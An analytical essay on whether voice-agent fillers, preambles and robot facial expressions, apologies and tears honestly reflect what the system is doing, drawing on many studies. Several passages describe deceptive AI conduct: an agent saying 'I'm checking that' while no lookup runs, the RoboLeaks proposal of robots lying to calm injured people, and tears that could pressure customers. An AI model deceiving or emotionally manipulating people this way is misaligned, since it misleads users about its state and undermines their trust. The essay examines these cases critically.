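Filler words added only to sound natural could still lose a business customers. If a dentist's voice agent says "Um, I'll see whether we can fit you in on Thursday", a caller may remember this as a refusal and book with another dentist. Replacing the "um" with silence does not solve the problem. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds can also come across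 as a negative answer.

### Where the wait comes from

Voice agents need fillers because they usually answer more slowly than people do. In a conventional agent built around a language model, the delay accumulates over four steps:

1. **Detecting the end of the turn.** A small model called a turn detector guesses whether the person has finished speaking or only paused. If it guesses too soon, the agent interrupts; if it waits too long, the agent seems sluggish.
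2. **Transcription.** Speech recognition software converts the recorded speech into text.
3. **Generation.** The language model reads the text and writes a reply. This takes longer if the model reasons at length first, or has to consult another program such as a booking system.
4. **Speech synthesis.** Another model turns the reply into audio. It can start on the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second, but many systems wait for the whole reply.

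Maslych and colleagues measured an average delay of 1.47 seconds for the last three steps, using a small language model on their own computer. Participants pressed a button when they finished speaking, so the system did not have to detect the end of the turn. Even without that step, the delay was about seven times the typical 200-millisecond gap between human speakers.

A filler can start long before the answer because the software only needs to detect that the person has finished speaking. It can then play a recorded "hmm" while the transcription begins. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) had their virtual character play a filler about half a second after the user stopped speaking. The software picked one of 24 recordings at random, and the answer followed about 2 seconds after the user's last word.

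When the software chooses a "hmm" regardless of the question, the sound shows that the system has registered the end of a turn and is working on something. It can't show that the question is hard. The character may make the same sound before it gives its name and before it describes its plans in life.

Newer designs reduce the wait. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes GPT-Live, an OpenAI voice model that listens and speaks at the same time, so it needs no separate component to detect when it should start speaking. When a question calls for deeper reasoning or a search, the voice model passes it to a larger model, such as GPT-5.5, and keeps talking in the meantime. The engineers describe this as separating "talking" from deeper "thinking".

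In such a system, one model says "hmm" and a larger model works out the answer. A pause in speech could coincide with heavy computation in the larger model, or with none. The larger model could also still be computing while the other speaks fluently, so fluent speech is no longer a sign that the system has finished thinking.

### Finger tapping against a progress bar

A machine can show that it is busy without imitating human hesitations. *Robot Feedback Design for Response Delay* (Kang, Nam and Kwak, 2023) compared a human-like signal with a machine-like one on a robot arm that took 10 seconds to respond to each request.

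To design the human-like signal, the researchers filmed ten people solving riddles. All ten used fillers such as "uh" or "um", and nine tapped the table with their fingers, so the robot arm tapped its fingers and said "um". For the machine-like signal, a strip of lights on the arm filled up like a progress bar while the robot beeped. In a third version, the arm did nothing for 10 seconds.

The first experiment had 36 participants, each of whom saw all three versions. Half gave the robot simple commands, such as to put a can in box B. The others read it a logic puzzle about suspects and witnesses and told it to put the can in the box with the right answer. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

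| Task and rating | No signal | Tapping and "um" | Progress bar and beeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple command: speed of response | 2.91 | 2.20 | 3.65 |
| Simple command: quality of service | 4.22 | 3.67 | 5.06 |
| Logic puzzle: speed of response | 3.50 | 4.19 | 4.80 |
| Logic puzzle: quality of service | 4.87 | 5.46 | 5.81 |

The progress bar did best on both tasks, although its lead over the "um" was significant only for simple commands. The "um" was not significantly better than silence for either task, but its effect differed significantly between the tasks for ratings of both speed (p = .006) and service (p = .022). Compared with silence, it tended to lower the ratings after a simple command and raise them after a puzzle.

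Expected difficulty may explain this, as it did in Efendić and colleagues' work on slow algorithms, because identifying box B should not take 10 seconds of thought. Kang and colleagues suggest that a robot that taps its fingers and says "um" after such a command can seem to be delaying on purpose because it does not want to do the job. People would then be over-attributing reluctance to the robot instead of thought. The researchers did not ask participants whether they saw the robot this way, so the explanation is a guess.

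The experiment's comparison of human and machine styles also mixed style with information, because the progress bar, unlike the tapping, showed how much of the wait remained. Testing a looping light, or a robot that said "give me ten seconds", would have separated the two.

Like the "um", the progress bar did not reflect any computation. Participants watched the arm on a monitor, and an experimenter played a prerecorded clip after each request, so the lights showed only the progress of the clip. A scripted progress bar may be more misleading than a scripted "um", because people are used to progress bars that track a real process. However, the bar did correctly indicate when the robot would move.

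Kang and colleagues then tried a more sociable task, in which people asked the arm about the weather and what to wear, and it answered by putting the can in a labelled box. This time the "um" and the progress bar did not differ significantly on any measure. For sociability, the "um" scored 4.94, the progress bar 4.18 and silence 2.99. Both signals were rated better than silence on perceived speed, sociability and overall evaluation, but only the "um" made the robot significantly easier to understand than silence.

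The evidence from this second experiment is weaker than its sample suggests. The 36 new participants reportedly each saw all three versions, which should give 108 sets of ratings, but the statistics in the paper imply only 54. The researchers also replaced the service scale with a different one, so comparing the two experiments does not directly show that the "um" fared better in the second because the conversation was social.

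Silence did badly because, across both experiments, most people who saw the silent version did not realise the robot was processing. Some asked the experimenter whether they should repeat the command, and others thought the robot had broken. Both signals could prevent that mistake without convincing anyone that the robot was thinking.

### Thinking characters in virtual reality

An animated character in a virtual-reality headset can show hesitation with its whole body. Three recent studies have compared this with loading icons and progress bars. Their results for perceived intelligence matter most here, because a character that seems to be thinking might also seem more intelligent.

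Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents*, asked 24 people to interview four virtual job applicants. Before answering, each applicant waited 2, 4 or 8 seconds, in random order. During the wait, one made thinking gestures, looked away and sometimes said "hmm". Another had a progress bar on a badge, a third had one in a thought bubble, and the fourth did none of these things.

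People found the response times more appropriate when the applicant acted out thinking (5.83 out of 7) than when the applicant did nothing (4.04), although the waits were the same. Sixteen of the 24 people preferred the version that acted out thinking. It also scored highest for intelligence, at 5.67 against 5.19 to 5.34 for the others, but the differences were not significant (p = .097).

One participant liked being able to "follow the agent's thinking process". There was no such process, because the researchers had written the answers in advance and the length of each wait was unrelated to the question. The remark is closer to evidence of over-attribution than a rating is, since the participant volunteered it. But it is a single remark in a study of 24 people, and it could be a loose description of the animation.

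Maslych and colleagues tested a more realistic conversation. Their 54 participants spoke freely with nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum, and a language model wrote the characters' replies. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. While the participants waited, some characters turned their heads, touched their chins and said a filler such as "Hmm, let's see...", some had a loading icon and a processing sound, and some did neither.

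The answer was normally ready after about 1.5 seconds, and the software then held it back. For most of each longer wait, the character therefore looked thoughtful even though its answer was ready. In the 6.5-second condition, this lasted about 5 seconds.

The pose made the 4-second and 6.5-second waits seem shorter but did not significantly improve the competence rating or any of the other four ratings. A long wait without fillers made the characters seem less competent than a short one did, whereas people in the chatbot experiment rated delayed text as more thoughtful. In a spoken conversation, 6.5 seconds may be long enough to seem like a fault.

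Arora and colleagues tested gestures separately from sounds. Eighteen people talked in a virtual café with Alex, a character running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash who played a childhood friend visiting from university. During waits of about 2 seconds, Alex tapped his fingers or folded his arms and looked around, said something like "hmm", had a loading icon above his head, or did nothing. In this study, the fillers covered real delays while the system was working.

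Gestures made Alex seem more alive (4.22 out of 5) than the icon (3.39) or spoken fillers (3.44) did. Doing nothing scored 3.67, which was not significantly lower than the score for gestures after correction for multiple comparisons. Gestures also scored higher than doing nothing for intelligence (4.06 against 3.61), but that difference was not significant after correction either (p = .096).

None of the three studies established that acting out thought makes a character seem more intelligent or competent, but they don't rule it out either. In both of the studies that asked about intelligence, ratings were about half a standard deviation higher with thinking gestures, and samples of 24 and 18 could easily be too small to detect an effect of that size. Sounds without gestures may even do harm. Gonzales and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeong and others in which a voice agent seemed less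 intelligent when it used fillers. In another experiment, by Liu and others, fillers in a sales conversation made customers suspect an ulterior motive and become less willing to buy.

The effect on waiting is better supported, but researchers give very different advice based on it. Arora and colleagues tell designers to "Hide the System, Reveal the Character", and to avoid loading icons in waits of under three or four seconds because the icons remind people that they are talking to software. Maslych and colleagues warn that people may check a humanlike system's answers less carefully, and suggest that a plain indicator, or no filler at all, could suit systems where accuracy matters more than being liked.

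The warning also applies to Alex, the café character. One visitor said of Alex's gestures that "it felt polite to wait". This feeling is harmless in a chat with a pretend friend, but in a medical conversation a designer might prefer people to remember that they are waiting for a program.

### "I'm checking that" and "hmm"

Voice agents can also fill a wait by saying what they are doing. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) recommends telling the model to say one short line, such as "I'm checking that now", and then immediately call the tool, an outside program such as one that looks up an account. OpenAI calls the spoken line a preamble and says it helps mask the delay.

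OpenAI's guidance for a later model, gpt-realtime-2, advises developers to have the agent avoid common fillers such as "Hmm...", "Let me think..." and "One moment while I process that...", and prefer lines such as "I'll check that order now" or "I'll look up your appointment details". These preambles should describe the action, not the internal reasoning, and the agent should skip them when it can answer at once. A "hmm" before every reply, like the ones Alex gave, would break several of these rules.

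OpenAI warns that badly used preambles turn into filler and make the wait seem longer. It doesn't cite honesty as a reason, and its list of phrases to avoid includes a promise to reason through a question carefully, which could be true, since gpt-realtime-2 can reason before it speaks. Still, although the rule was made for speed, it leads agents to say things that somebody can check.

"I'm checking your booking" is true if the agent has sent a request to the booking system and is waiting for the result, and false if it has sent no request. An engineer can check by comparing the time of the sentence with the time of the request in the system's logs. "Hmm" asserts nothing, so it can't be false, but it can mislead by suggesting a state the agent isn't in. A company can always reply that it was just a noise.

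A filler can become false by accident. protoLabsAI's *Natural-Sounding Fillers* describes a small open-source project that once used a second language model to write the fillers. The tool sometimes finished before the filler was ready, so a user might hear the temperature, then three seconds of silence, and then "let me check the weather". The developers fixed this by having the model that calls the tool also write the filler, in the same stream of output.

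In GPT-Live, one model speaks while another does the checking. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that the work has started. The voice model has to send a separate internal request, and without it the agent could sound busy and helpful while nothing happens. The instructions should tell the voice model to send this request before it gives any answer that depends on the result, and not to guess the result while it waits.

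Failing to announce a lookup is less harmful than announcing one that isn't happening. A developer complained in *Realtime API Preamble Inconsistent*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that an earlier model left out the preamble in about a third of its tool calls. Suppose an agent similarly announces only 200 of the 300 lookups it makes over 1,000 replies, and wrongly announces a lookup before 7 of the other 700 replies. A caller who hears "I'm checking" can then be about 97% sure that a lookup is happening, because 200 of the 207 announcements are true. If the caller hears no announcement, there is still about a 13% chance of a lookup. If the agent instead said "hmm" before all 1,000 replies, hearing it wouldn't change the caller's estimate from 30%, the share of all replies that involve a lookup.

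If a lookup takes a twentieth of a second, an agent that says "I'm checking that for you" in a slow, concerned voice may seem to be taking more trouble than it is, even though the statement is true. "Let me think" is harder to classify because it sounds like a statement about the agent's mind, but people often say it only to keep their turn. As with a chatbot's "thinking" label, a developer could make the phrase state-linked by allowing it only while a reasoning model is running.

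Listening sounds can mislead in a similar way. GPT-Live can say "mm-hmm" while the caller is still talking, and developers set how often it does so in the written instructions, from never to very frequently. One of OpenAI's sample instructions, for a fitness coach, asks for roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. Frequent sounds are poor evidence that the agent is following closely, because their number depends largely on a target the developer chose before the call. Each sound may still respond to something the caller said, since the model processes speech as it arrives.

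OpenAI's own examples do not always stick to describing actions. The instructions for Jules, a sample GPT-Live character who serves as a whiteboard brainstorming partner, call for a "relaxed, musing cadence, and little thinking pauses". The pauses are part of how Jules speaks, like an accent, and the instructions do not tie them to the moments when the larger model is working.

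## Sad and apologetic robot faces and the appearance of sincerity

A sad face after a mistake suggests that a robot is sorry, which may lead people to forgive it or keep relying on it. *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) examined how people respond to a robot that drops an egg and apologises.

### Three candidates for a kitchen job

The researchers asked volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory to choose a kitchen assistant from three candidates. All three were the same robot, BERT2, which has a humanoid upper body and a partly digital face. Its cap showed which candidate it represented. The robot handed the volunteer polystyrene eggs and salt for an imaginary omelette, then invited them to whisk.

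BERT A worked in silence and dropped nothing. BERT B was also silent but dropped its third egg, then tried again with its palm facing up. BERT C dropped an egg and made the same correction, but it could talk. It asked whether the person was ready before each handover. After the drop it made an exaggerated sad face, said "I'm sorry" and warned that it would try something different. At the end it asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job, though it could recognise only "yes" and "no".

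The researchers recruited 23 people aged 22 to 72 and discarded the data from two because the robot had malfunctioned. The other 21 each worked with all three candidates, in varying orders, rated them from 1 to 5 and picked one for the job:

| Candidate | Chosen by | Satisfaction | Trust | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: silent, no mistake | 6 | 2.23 | 2.57 | 2.52 |
| B: silent, dropped an egg | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
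| C: talked, dropped an egg, apologised | 15 | 2.76 | 2.66 | 2.23 |

The task took about 50% longer with C, or roughly two extra minutes. Speech recognition failed in at least nine of the 21 runs, and one person had to say "yes" four times before C let go of an egg. Even so, people felt less rushed with C than with A, and only one said they would have chosen C if it had been faster.

The 15 to 6 preference for C over A could be due to chance. If people had been equally likely to choose either, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. C's small lead over A in trust was not significant, and neither was its lead in satisfaction after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that people preferred C to B is stronger, since C scored significantly higher on both measures and nobody gave B the job.

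The experiment can't show how much the sad face contributed, because C's questions, apology, warning and expression weren't tested separately. One participant said that C's talking "stopped me wondering what was happening next", which is a good reason to prefer a robot regardless of its expression. B surprised almost everyone by changing its method without announcing it.

### Sympathy, belief and reliance

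Someone who sees BERT's sad face might feel sorry for the robot, believe its regret is sincere, or become more willing to rely on it. A person can have one of these reactions without the others. People feel sorry for cartoon characters they know are drawings, and they rely on smoke alarms without thinking the alarms care about them.

Hamacher and colleagues found signs of sympathy. At least six people visibly reacted to the sad face, and three seemed to copy it. When C asked for the job, at least nine seemed unsure how to answer. One man wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad and underlined the second word. Another participant said, "It felt appropriate to say no, but I felt really bad saying it."

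He added that he felt even worse when the robot's face was really sad. But the researchers had not programmed C to react to a refusal, so the robot never made the sad face he described. He may have read sadness into its resting expression because he expected it, or confused the refusal with the earlier moment when the egg fell. Either way, one display of sadness had shaped how he saw the robot afterwards. This is a single case, but he was probably not just agreeing with a questionnaire, because he described something that did not happen.

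The researchers also report that people may lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings. Their clearest example is a woman who first answered "maybe" when C asked for the job. C could not understand that answer, so she said "yes", and then chose A on the questionnaire. She may have been sparing C's feelings, but she may also have wanted to end the conversation. She told the researchers that being limited to "yes" or "no" had made her uncomfortable.

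The counts of reactions are rough. Two observers coded a tenth of the video and agreed poorly, so the researchers used the recordings to illustrate the questionnaire results instead of analysing them systematically. Sociable behaviour is also weak evidence of belief, since five people talked to the silent candidates even though the researchers had told them the candidates could not respond.

The trust ratings and the choice of candidate come closest to measuring reliance. People trusted C about as much as A, which had dropped nothing, and more than B, which had dropped the same number of eggs as C and corrected itself in the same way. C's manner therefore increased people's trust in it without making it less likely to drop an egg. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because C's warnings made it easier to work with. But even C's average rating was below the midpoint of the scale, and the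 eggs were polystyrene, so people had little to lose by trusting the robot.

The questionnaire had no item on whether C's regret seemed sincere. One participant said that C let them know "when he realized that he had dropped the egg", but realising a mistake is different from regretting it, and much easier to build into a robot. BERT's program included both the mistake and the apology, so the robot did not need to detect that it had dropped the egg.

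A kitchen robot could be built to apologise only when sensors in its hand register a slip. Suppose it drops 50 eggs in 1,000 handovers, and the sensors detect 45 of the drops and give 5 false alarms. Then 90% of its apologies would follow a real drop. They would not be evidence of regret, and the robot would be just as likely to drop the next egg unless the same signal also changed its grip. People often take a human apology as a sign that the person will be more careful, but a robot's apology justifies that inference only if the robot's behaviour also changes.

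### Judging whether an apology is sincere

An earlier experiment, reported in *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal* (Jost, Le Pévédic and Duhaut, 2012), did measure perceived sincerity. Its 60 participants, aged 10 to 57 and recruited at a robotics competition, imagined that they had disliked a film recommended by a small humanoid robot. The robot said it was really sorry and made one of three gestures. After each gesture, participants judged whether the robot seemed to express what it thought (the measure of sincerity) and whether its expression was plausible.

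When the robot spoke with an apologetic gesture, 58 of the 60 participants called it "rather" or "totally" sincere. When it said the same words and only lowered its head gently, 33 did. When it apologised with a gesture of intense joy, the answers on sincerity showed no significant pattern. The paper's test statistics are roughly twice as large as 60 answers could produce, but the majority of 58 to 2 is clear enough without a test.

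Because the words stayed the same, this experiment shows the effect of body language more clearly than the one with BERT. But every participant saw all three gestures, so it was obvious which one matched the apology. People might also say that a good puppet "seems to express what it thinks". No participant had watched a bad film on the robot's advice, so they had nothing to forgive, and the researchers did not ask whether they would take its next recommendation.

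In a second experiment, 26 students watched the robot hold four conversations with an experimenter about holidays and hiking. The robot made some unsuitable gestures at random. In about two thirds of their answers, the students still rated it highly attentive, although it was following the researchers' scripts. Jost and colleagues conclude that people forgive a robot's occasional lapses, but these students were only watching, so the lapses did not affect them.

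### An expressive robot that interrupts

Designers often assume that people will trust a lifelike, expressive robot and so be more forgiving of its mistakes. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory, where a hidden operator controlled Pepper from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and gave brief affirmations such as "uh-huh" while listening. For the others, it followed the same script but stayed motionless.

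Each man had three interactions with the robot Pepper. The first was four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. In the second, he chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. In the third, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could then change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with illogical arguments and asked him to repeat himself.

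The researchers gave the men questionnaires and also measured their behaviour by counting how often they changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They tested the men's saliva three times for the hormone oxytocin and recorded activity at the front of the brain with a sensor worn on the forehead.

Once Pepper began to make mistakes, its influence on decisions fell by more than half. Trust in both versions dropped sharply, so expressiveness did not prevent the loss.

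Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. Four of the researchers are more careful in the body of their article for general readers, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). They write that mistakes reduced trust and influence with either version, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the mistakes. The scientific paper's abstract says that expressiveness "amplified" the effects of errors, but its evidence concerns brain activity and hormones, not the size of the fall in trust.

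That evidence concerns two regions of the prefrontal cortex. One helps people notice broken expectations, and the other helps them infer what others intend. When the expressive Pepper made mistakes, activity rose in both regions and they became more closely coordinated. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. This chain did not appear with the motionless robot.

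The researchers were surprised to find that oxytocin, popularly known as the "love hormone", rose as trust fell. They interpret the rise as a sign of suspicion. They think people treated the expressive robot's mistakes as social offences and the motionless robot's as technical glitches.

This may be right, but the analysis behind the chain was exploratory, and each version of Pepper had only about 25 participants. The researchers did not manipulate oxytocin, so they can't tell whether it made people more suspicious or just rose along with something else. People may be annoyed when a robot keeps interrupting them, but not suspicious of it. The mistakes also came in the last part of a long session. The team's additional analyses, which included a varied order, only weakly supported the same pattern.

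The drop in influence also doesn't necessarily show a loss of trust. Pepper's arguments became illogical in the third interaction, so a man who was no longer swayed by them may have been judging them on their merits. A better test of trust would have Pepper interrupt and ramble during the small talk and then give good advice, to see whether people still ignored the advice.

BERT's apology seemed to help after a mistake, while Pepper's nods and gestures did not. One likely reason is that BERT C gave a spoken apology and warning that B did not, whereas the two Peppers used the same script. Those words may have helped C more than its sad face did. The mistakes also differed, since BERT dropped an egg, which looks like an accident, while Pepper interrupted, which looks rude, perhaps especially after an hour of nodding. Ayaz and colleagues next want to test whether Pepper could repair trust by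 acknowledging a mistake, apologising or signalling good intentions.

The participants were all young men and the team used a single robot, so the pattern may not hold for other people or machines. The result still shows that expressiveness doesn't always protect trust. In Drexel's account, de Visser concludes that reliability has to come first.

### Nexi's crossed arms

Some expressive movements can lower trust even when a robot makes no mistakes. DeSteno and colleagues showed this in 2012 with Nexi, a robot with an expressive face and movable arms. They had first filmed pairs of strangers talking before an economic game in which each player decided how much to share. The combination of touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away was associated with selfish play.

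Hidden operators then had Nexi make either these movements or others while it talked with people. People who saw the four movements judged Nexi less trustworthy and were less generous to it in the game.

The movements gave some information about how a human partner would play, but none about Nexi, because the experimenters chose Nexi's movements. As with the other robots, the participants' choices do not show whether they thought Nexi had selfish intentions or just felt uneasy with it.

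### Robots that give away their own lies

In *RoboLeaks*, a proposal presented at a robotics conference in March 2025, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues consider robots that lie for a person's benefit, for instance by playing down an injury to keep an accident victim calm. They suggest that such a robot should also "leak" signs of lying that look involuntary, so that its lies are humanlike but not completely hidden. These signs could be modelled on the frowns, rapid blinking and fidgeting that some psychologists associate with deception in people.

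A robot's leaked signs of lying could be far more informative than the human signs they imitate. If the robot's software marks a statement as false, that mark can trigger rapid blinking, which makes the blinking a state-linked cue. If the robot blinked rapidly before every lie and never before a true statement, anyone who knew what the blinking meant could easily tell when it was lying.

Most listeners would not know what the robot's frown meant, and their experience with people would be a poor guide. Esposito and colleagues cite work by Levine in which only a higher voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable signs of lying, and even those may fade or reverse. A frown is even less reliable because it is also part of the thinking face that Nikola showed. Someone who saw the robot frown could conclude that it was lying, thinking or annoyed.

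A deeper difficulty with the proposal is that a comforting lie works only if the accident victim misses or misunderstands the nervousness meant to reveal it. In that case, the robot has been transparent only in a technical sense. Partial suspicion might be a compromise in a game, but it seems a bad thing to give a frightened patient. The nervousness would also be a second pretence, because it suggests that the robot is struggling to control itself.

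The 2025 paper proposes a test but reports no results. Students would play a problem-solving game with the robot, and the researchers would study how the leaks affected students' trust, their engagement and how humanlike and intentional they found the robot. The researchers cite an earlier finding that people attribute desires or plans to a robot when it appears to glance quickly and unintentionally at an object. Leaks might therefore increase over-attribution even if they exposed the lies. The most useful comparison would be of how often students caught the robot lying with and without the leaks.

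### Tears on request

A more conspicuous sign of emotion appeared in September 2026 in Yansyn-X2, a robot from the Chinese company Yanxi Technology. Engadget covered it under the headline *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (2026). According to Vörös's *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt* (2026), someone at the demonstration in Shanghai asked the robot whether it could cry, and a few seconds later it made a sad face and shed a single tear.

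According to Vörös, software analyses the tone and content of the conversation, then controls the mechanism that moves the silicone face. Finally, a system of tiny channels delivers a drop of liquid to the corner of the eye.

A tear could therefore follow either a request or a conversation that the software classifies as sad. In the first case, the tear shows that the robot has recognised the request. In the second, it reflects the software's estimate of the conversation's mood, which could be accurate. Neither trigger is sadness in the robot. Vörös says this kind of technology aims to recognise people's emotions and respond convincingly, not to make robots feel.

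If someone tells Yansyn-X2 about a death in the family and it cries, they can conclude that its software has probably classed the story as sad, but they have no grounds to think the robot shares their grief. People easily mistake its tears for grief because most people can't cry at will, so human tears are usually better evidence of feeling than words are. A robot's tears are no better evidence than its words, because it can pump out tears as easily as it can play "I'm sorry" through a loudspeaker.

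Vörös also mentions earlier research in which people judged robots friendlier and more trustworthy when their faces suited the mood of the conversation. That is reason enough for a company to want the feature, but the company could also benefit from customers' sympathy. BERT needed little more than an apology and one sad face to make people uncomfortable about refusing it a job. A robot that cried when a customer tried to cancel a subscription might make cancelling harder, even for someone who knew the tears came from a pump.

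## Expressions driven by a measured internal state

A robot's expression can also come from variables that control the rest of the machine. The best-known early example is Kismet, a robot head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, built by Cynthia Breazeal at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. It could move its eyes, eyelids, eyebrows, lips, ears and neck. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes the software in enough detail to trace one expression from camera input to lip movement.

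### From a shaken toy to a fearful face

Kismet's software summed up its situation in three numbers, each between -1,250 and 1,250. Arousal measured how stimulating things were, valence how favourable they were, and stance whether the robot should approach or withdraw. If someone shook a toy in front of its face, the software went through four steps:

1. It combined colour, size, motion and distance from the camera images to detect a toy, and classed the toy as threatening because it was too close and moving too fast.
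2. It gave the threatening toy an arousal of 1,200, a valence of -1,000 and a stance of -1,000. The designers had chosen these values.
3. It compared the numbers with a profile for each emotion. Very negative valence also suits sorrow, and high arousal also suits surprise, but only fear matched on all three. The emotion with the highest activation won control.
4. It blended stored facial postures in proportions set by the three numbers.

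There were nine stored postures. Six represented the two ends of each scale, and the others were special postures for anger, fear and disgust. The arousal part of the blend, for example, was:

α × (high-arousal posture) + (1 − α) × (low-arousal posture)

If the toy were the only influence and α rose evenly from 0 to 1 across the scale, an arousal of 1,200 would give 98% of the high-arousal posture and 2% of the low-arousal one, and the valence part would be 90% unhappy. The fear posture, with its grimacing lips, was blended in when the three numbers were close to that posture's own values.

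The fear variable also controlled what Kismet did next. The face changed at a lower level of activation than escape required, so the fearful look came first. If the person kept shaking the toy, Kismet closed its eyes and turned its head away. The look was therefore a useful warning, and the person could prevent the escape by backing off.

Kismet's emotional state also affected how it interpreted speech. The software treated a voice as soothing only if the robot was already distressed, which reduced confusion with neutral speech. Some other emotions had less effect. Sorrow mainly produced a sad display intended to attract sympathy and attention, and the use of joy and sorrow to shape learning was planned but not yet implemented.

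Breazeal puts "emotion" in quotation marks when she is drawing an analogy with people or animals. She told Discover, in *The Robot That Loves People*, that Kismet's behaviour was "not canned" but "being computed". Computing its behaviour makes Kismet different from a robot playing a recording, but it doesn't support the magazine's remark that Kismet likes playing with a toy dinosaur.

People can also misread an expression that accurately reflects a variable. Seventeen people, most of them 12-year-olds, matched pictures of Kismet's face to one of ten labels. They labelled sorrow correctly 83% of the time but fear only 47% of the time, and 18% mistook fear for joy. Breazeal suspects the mechanics of the lips caused this confusion, because their ends curved up slightly. Another seven people watched videos that included body movement, and six of them recognised fear.

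Kismet's most thought-like expression was a stern look with knitted brows, which it showed when it was making slow progress towards a goal. The variable behind this look measured delay, which can occur without the robot working anything out. A viewer might still have taken the look for concentration, as some did with Nikola's furrowed brow.

In another study, five women praised, scolded, soothed or called to Kismet in several languages. They watched its face to judge whether it had registered their tone, and repeated themselves until the expression changed. One kept scolding in a lower and lower voice until Kismet frowned. The sad face correctly showed that the software had recognised scolding, but some of the women said it made them feel "terrible" or "guilty". People can still read suffering into an expression that is linked to a real internal variable.

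### Looking away to keep the floor

A robot's gaze can track a computed variable unrelated to thinking. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* compared two versions of a Furhat robot. The simpler version looked away when it began to generate a response. It also looked away during every pause in its own speech to show that it hadn't finished.

The other version looked away only when a listener might otherwise take the pause as an invitation to speak. It relied on Voice Activity Projection, a model trained on about 1,000 hours of American telephone conversations. The model uses the last 30 seconds of sound to predict who will speak during the next two seconds. The researchers gave it the robot's synthetic voice as well as the person's, so that it could predict how a listener would interpret the robot's pauses.

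In one example, the robot says it is a huge fan of action movies, pauses, adds "especially ones with epic adventure scenes!" and pauses again before asking a question. The model predicts that only the second pause might cause confusion, so the robot needs to look away only then.

The gaze is linked to the robot's internal state and accurately signals that the robot has more to say. It doesn't show that the robot is searching for words, because the robot has already planned the rest of its turn.

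The 39 participants talked to both versions for seven minutes each, and 27 preferred the one with the prediction model. It interrupted them in 6.9% of its turns, compared with 16.6% for the simpler version, and its median response time was 1.5 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds. But the prediction model also determined when the robot could start and stop speaking, so these results don't show whether the gaze rule helped.

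The faster version also drafted replies while the person was still talking, so a thinking face shown only during the silence would not have reflected some of its computation.

*Knowing Where to Look* (Mishra and Skantze, 2022) describes simpler rules for an earlier Furhat system. The robot looked away during any planned pause longer than 0.8 seconds, since its speech software could calculate the length of pauses in advance. It also looked at an object about a second before naming it. Two players and the robot sorted cards together, for instance ordering animals by speed, but the researchers had randomised the robot's beliefs about the right order. A glance at the zebra card was a good sign that the robot was about to mention the zebra, but it didn't show that the robot had been considering how fast zebras run.

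### Glances that revealed a choice

Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues (2009), in *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots*, filmed two pairs of people playing a guessing game. One person secretly picked an object on a table, and the other asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. The first person often glanced at the object just before answering, apparently to check the answer, and such glances can give the secret away.

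The researchers programmed the same behaviour into two robots, Robovie, which has a stylised face, and Geminoid, which closely resembles a man. In half the rounds, the robot glanced at its chosen object for 0.4 seconds before answering two of the first three questions. In the other rounds, it waited equally long without glancing, so any difference had to come from the glance, not the pause.

Twenty-six students played eight rounds each with one of the robots, choosing from 14 objects. They needed fewer questions (p = .04) and less time (p = .02) when the robot glanced. The time saved was significant with Geminoid (p = .05) but not with Robovie, though this doesn't show that one robot's glances helped more than the other's. In a follow-up test, 12 people tried to identify the object a robot or person was looking at. They were right 32% of the time with Robovie, 40% with Geminoid and 38% with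 the person, compared with 7% by chance.

Here the robots' glances improved the students' performance because they pointed to a fact stored in the system. Mutlu and colleagues infer that the students attributed intentions to the robots, but the students could have used the glances as they would use an arrow. Several who noticed Robovie's glances said they attributed no intention to them.

The glance correctly indicated which object was the answer, but it also misleadingly suggested that the robot was checking a detail before answering, as a person would. The robots made no such check and had no need to look, because a hidden operator selected their answers.

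### Showing how uncertain a robot is

A display of uncertainty is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning the confidence it conveys matches how often the robot is right. If a robot appears 70% sure before each of 200 answers, about 140 of them should be correct. Bector and colleagues did not test their robot's hesitant arm movements this way.

The musical game in *Avant-Satie!* (Ribeiro and Paiva, 2022) comes closer to testing an informative display in use. In the study, 57 students tried to discover two tunes note by note on a floor piano while a robot arm called Adelino turned its face to follow them. For two thirds of the students, the robot took a "warm" or "cold" posture after each wrong guess, depending on how close the guess was. For the others, its posture stayed neutral. Nobody told the students that the robot might give hints.

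Students who got the hints made fewer mistakes (p = .015), though they seem to have taken longer. They also agreed more with statements about the robot's intention and motivation to help, including "The robot thought about helping me." They were right that the robot was giving hints, but this only required the software to compare two notes, so even an informative cue can lead people to credit a robot with thought.

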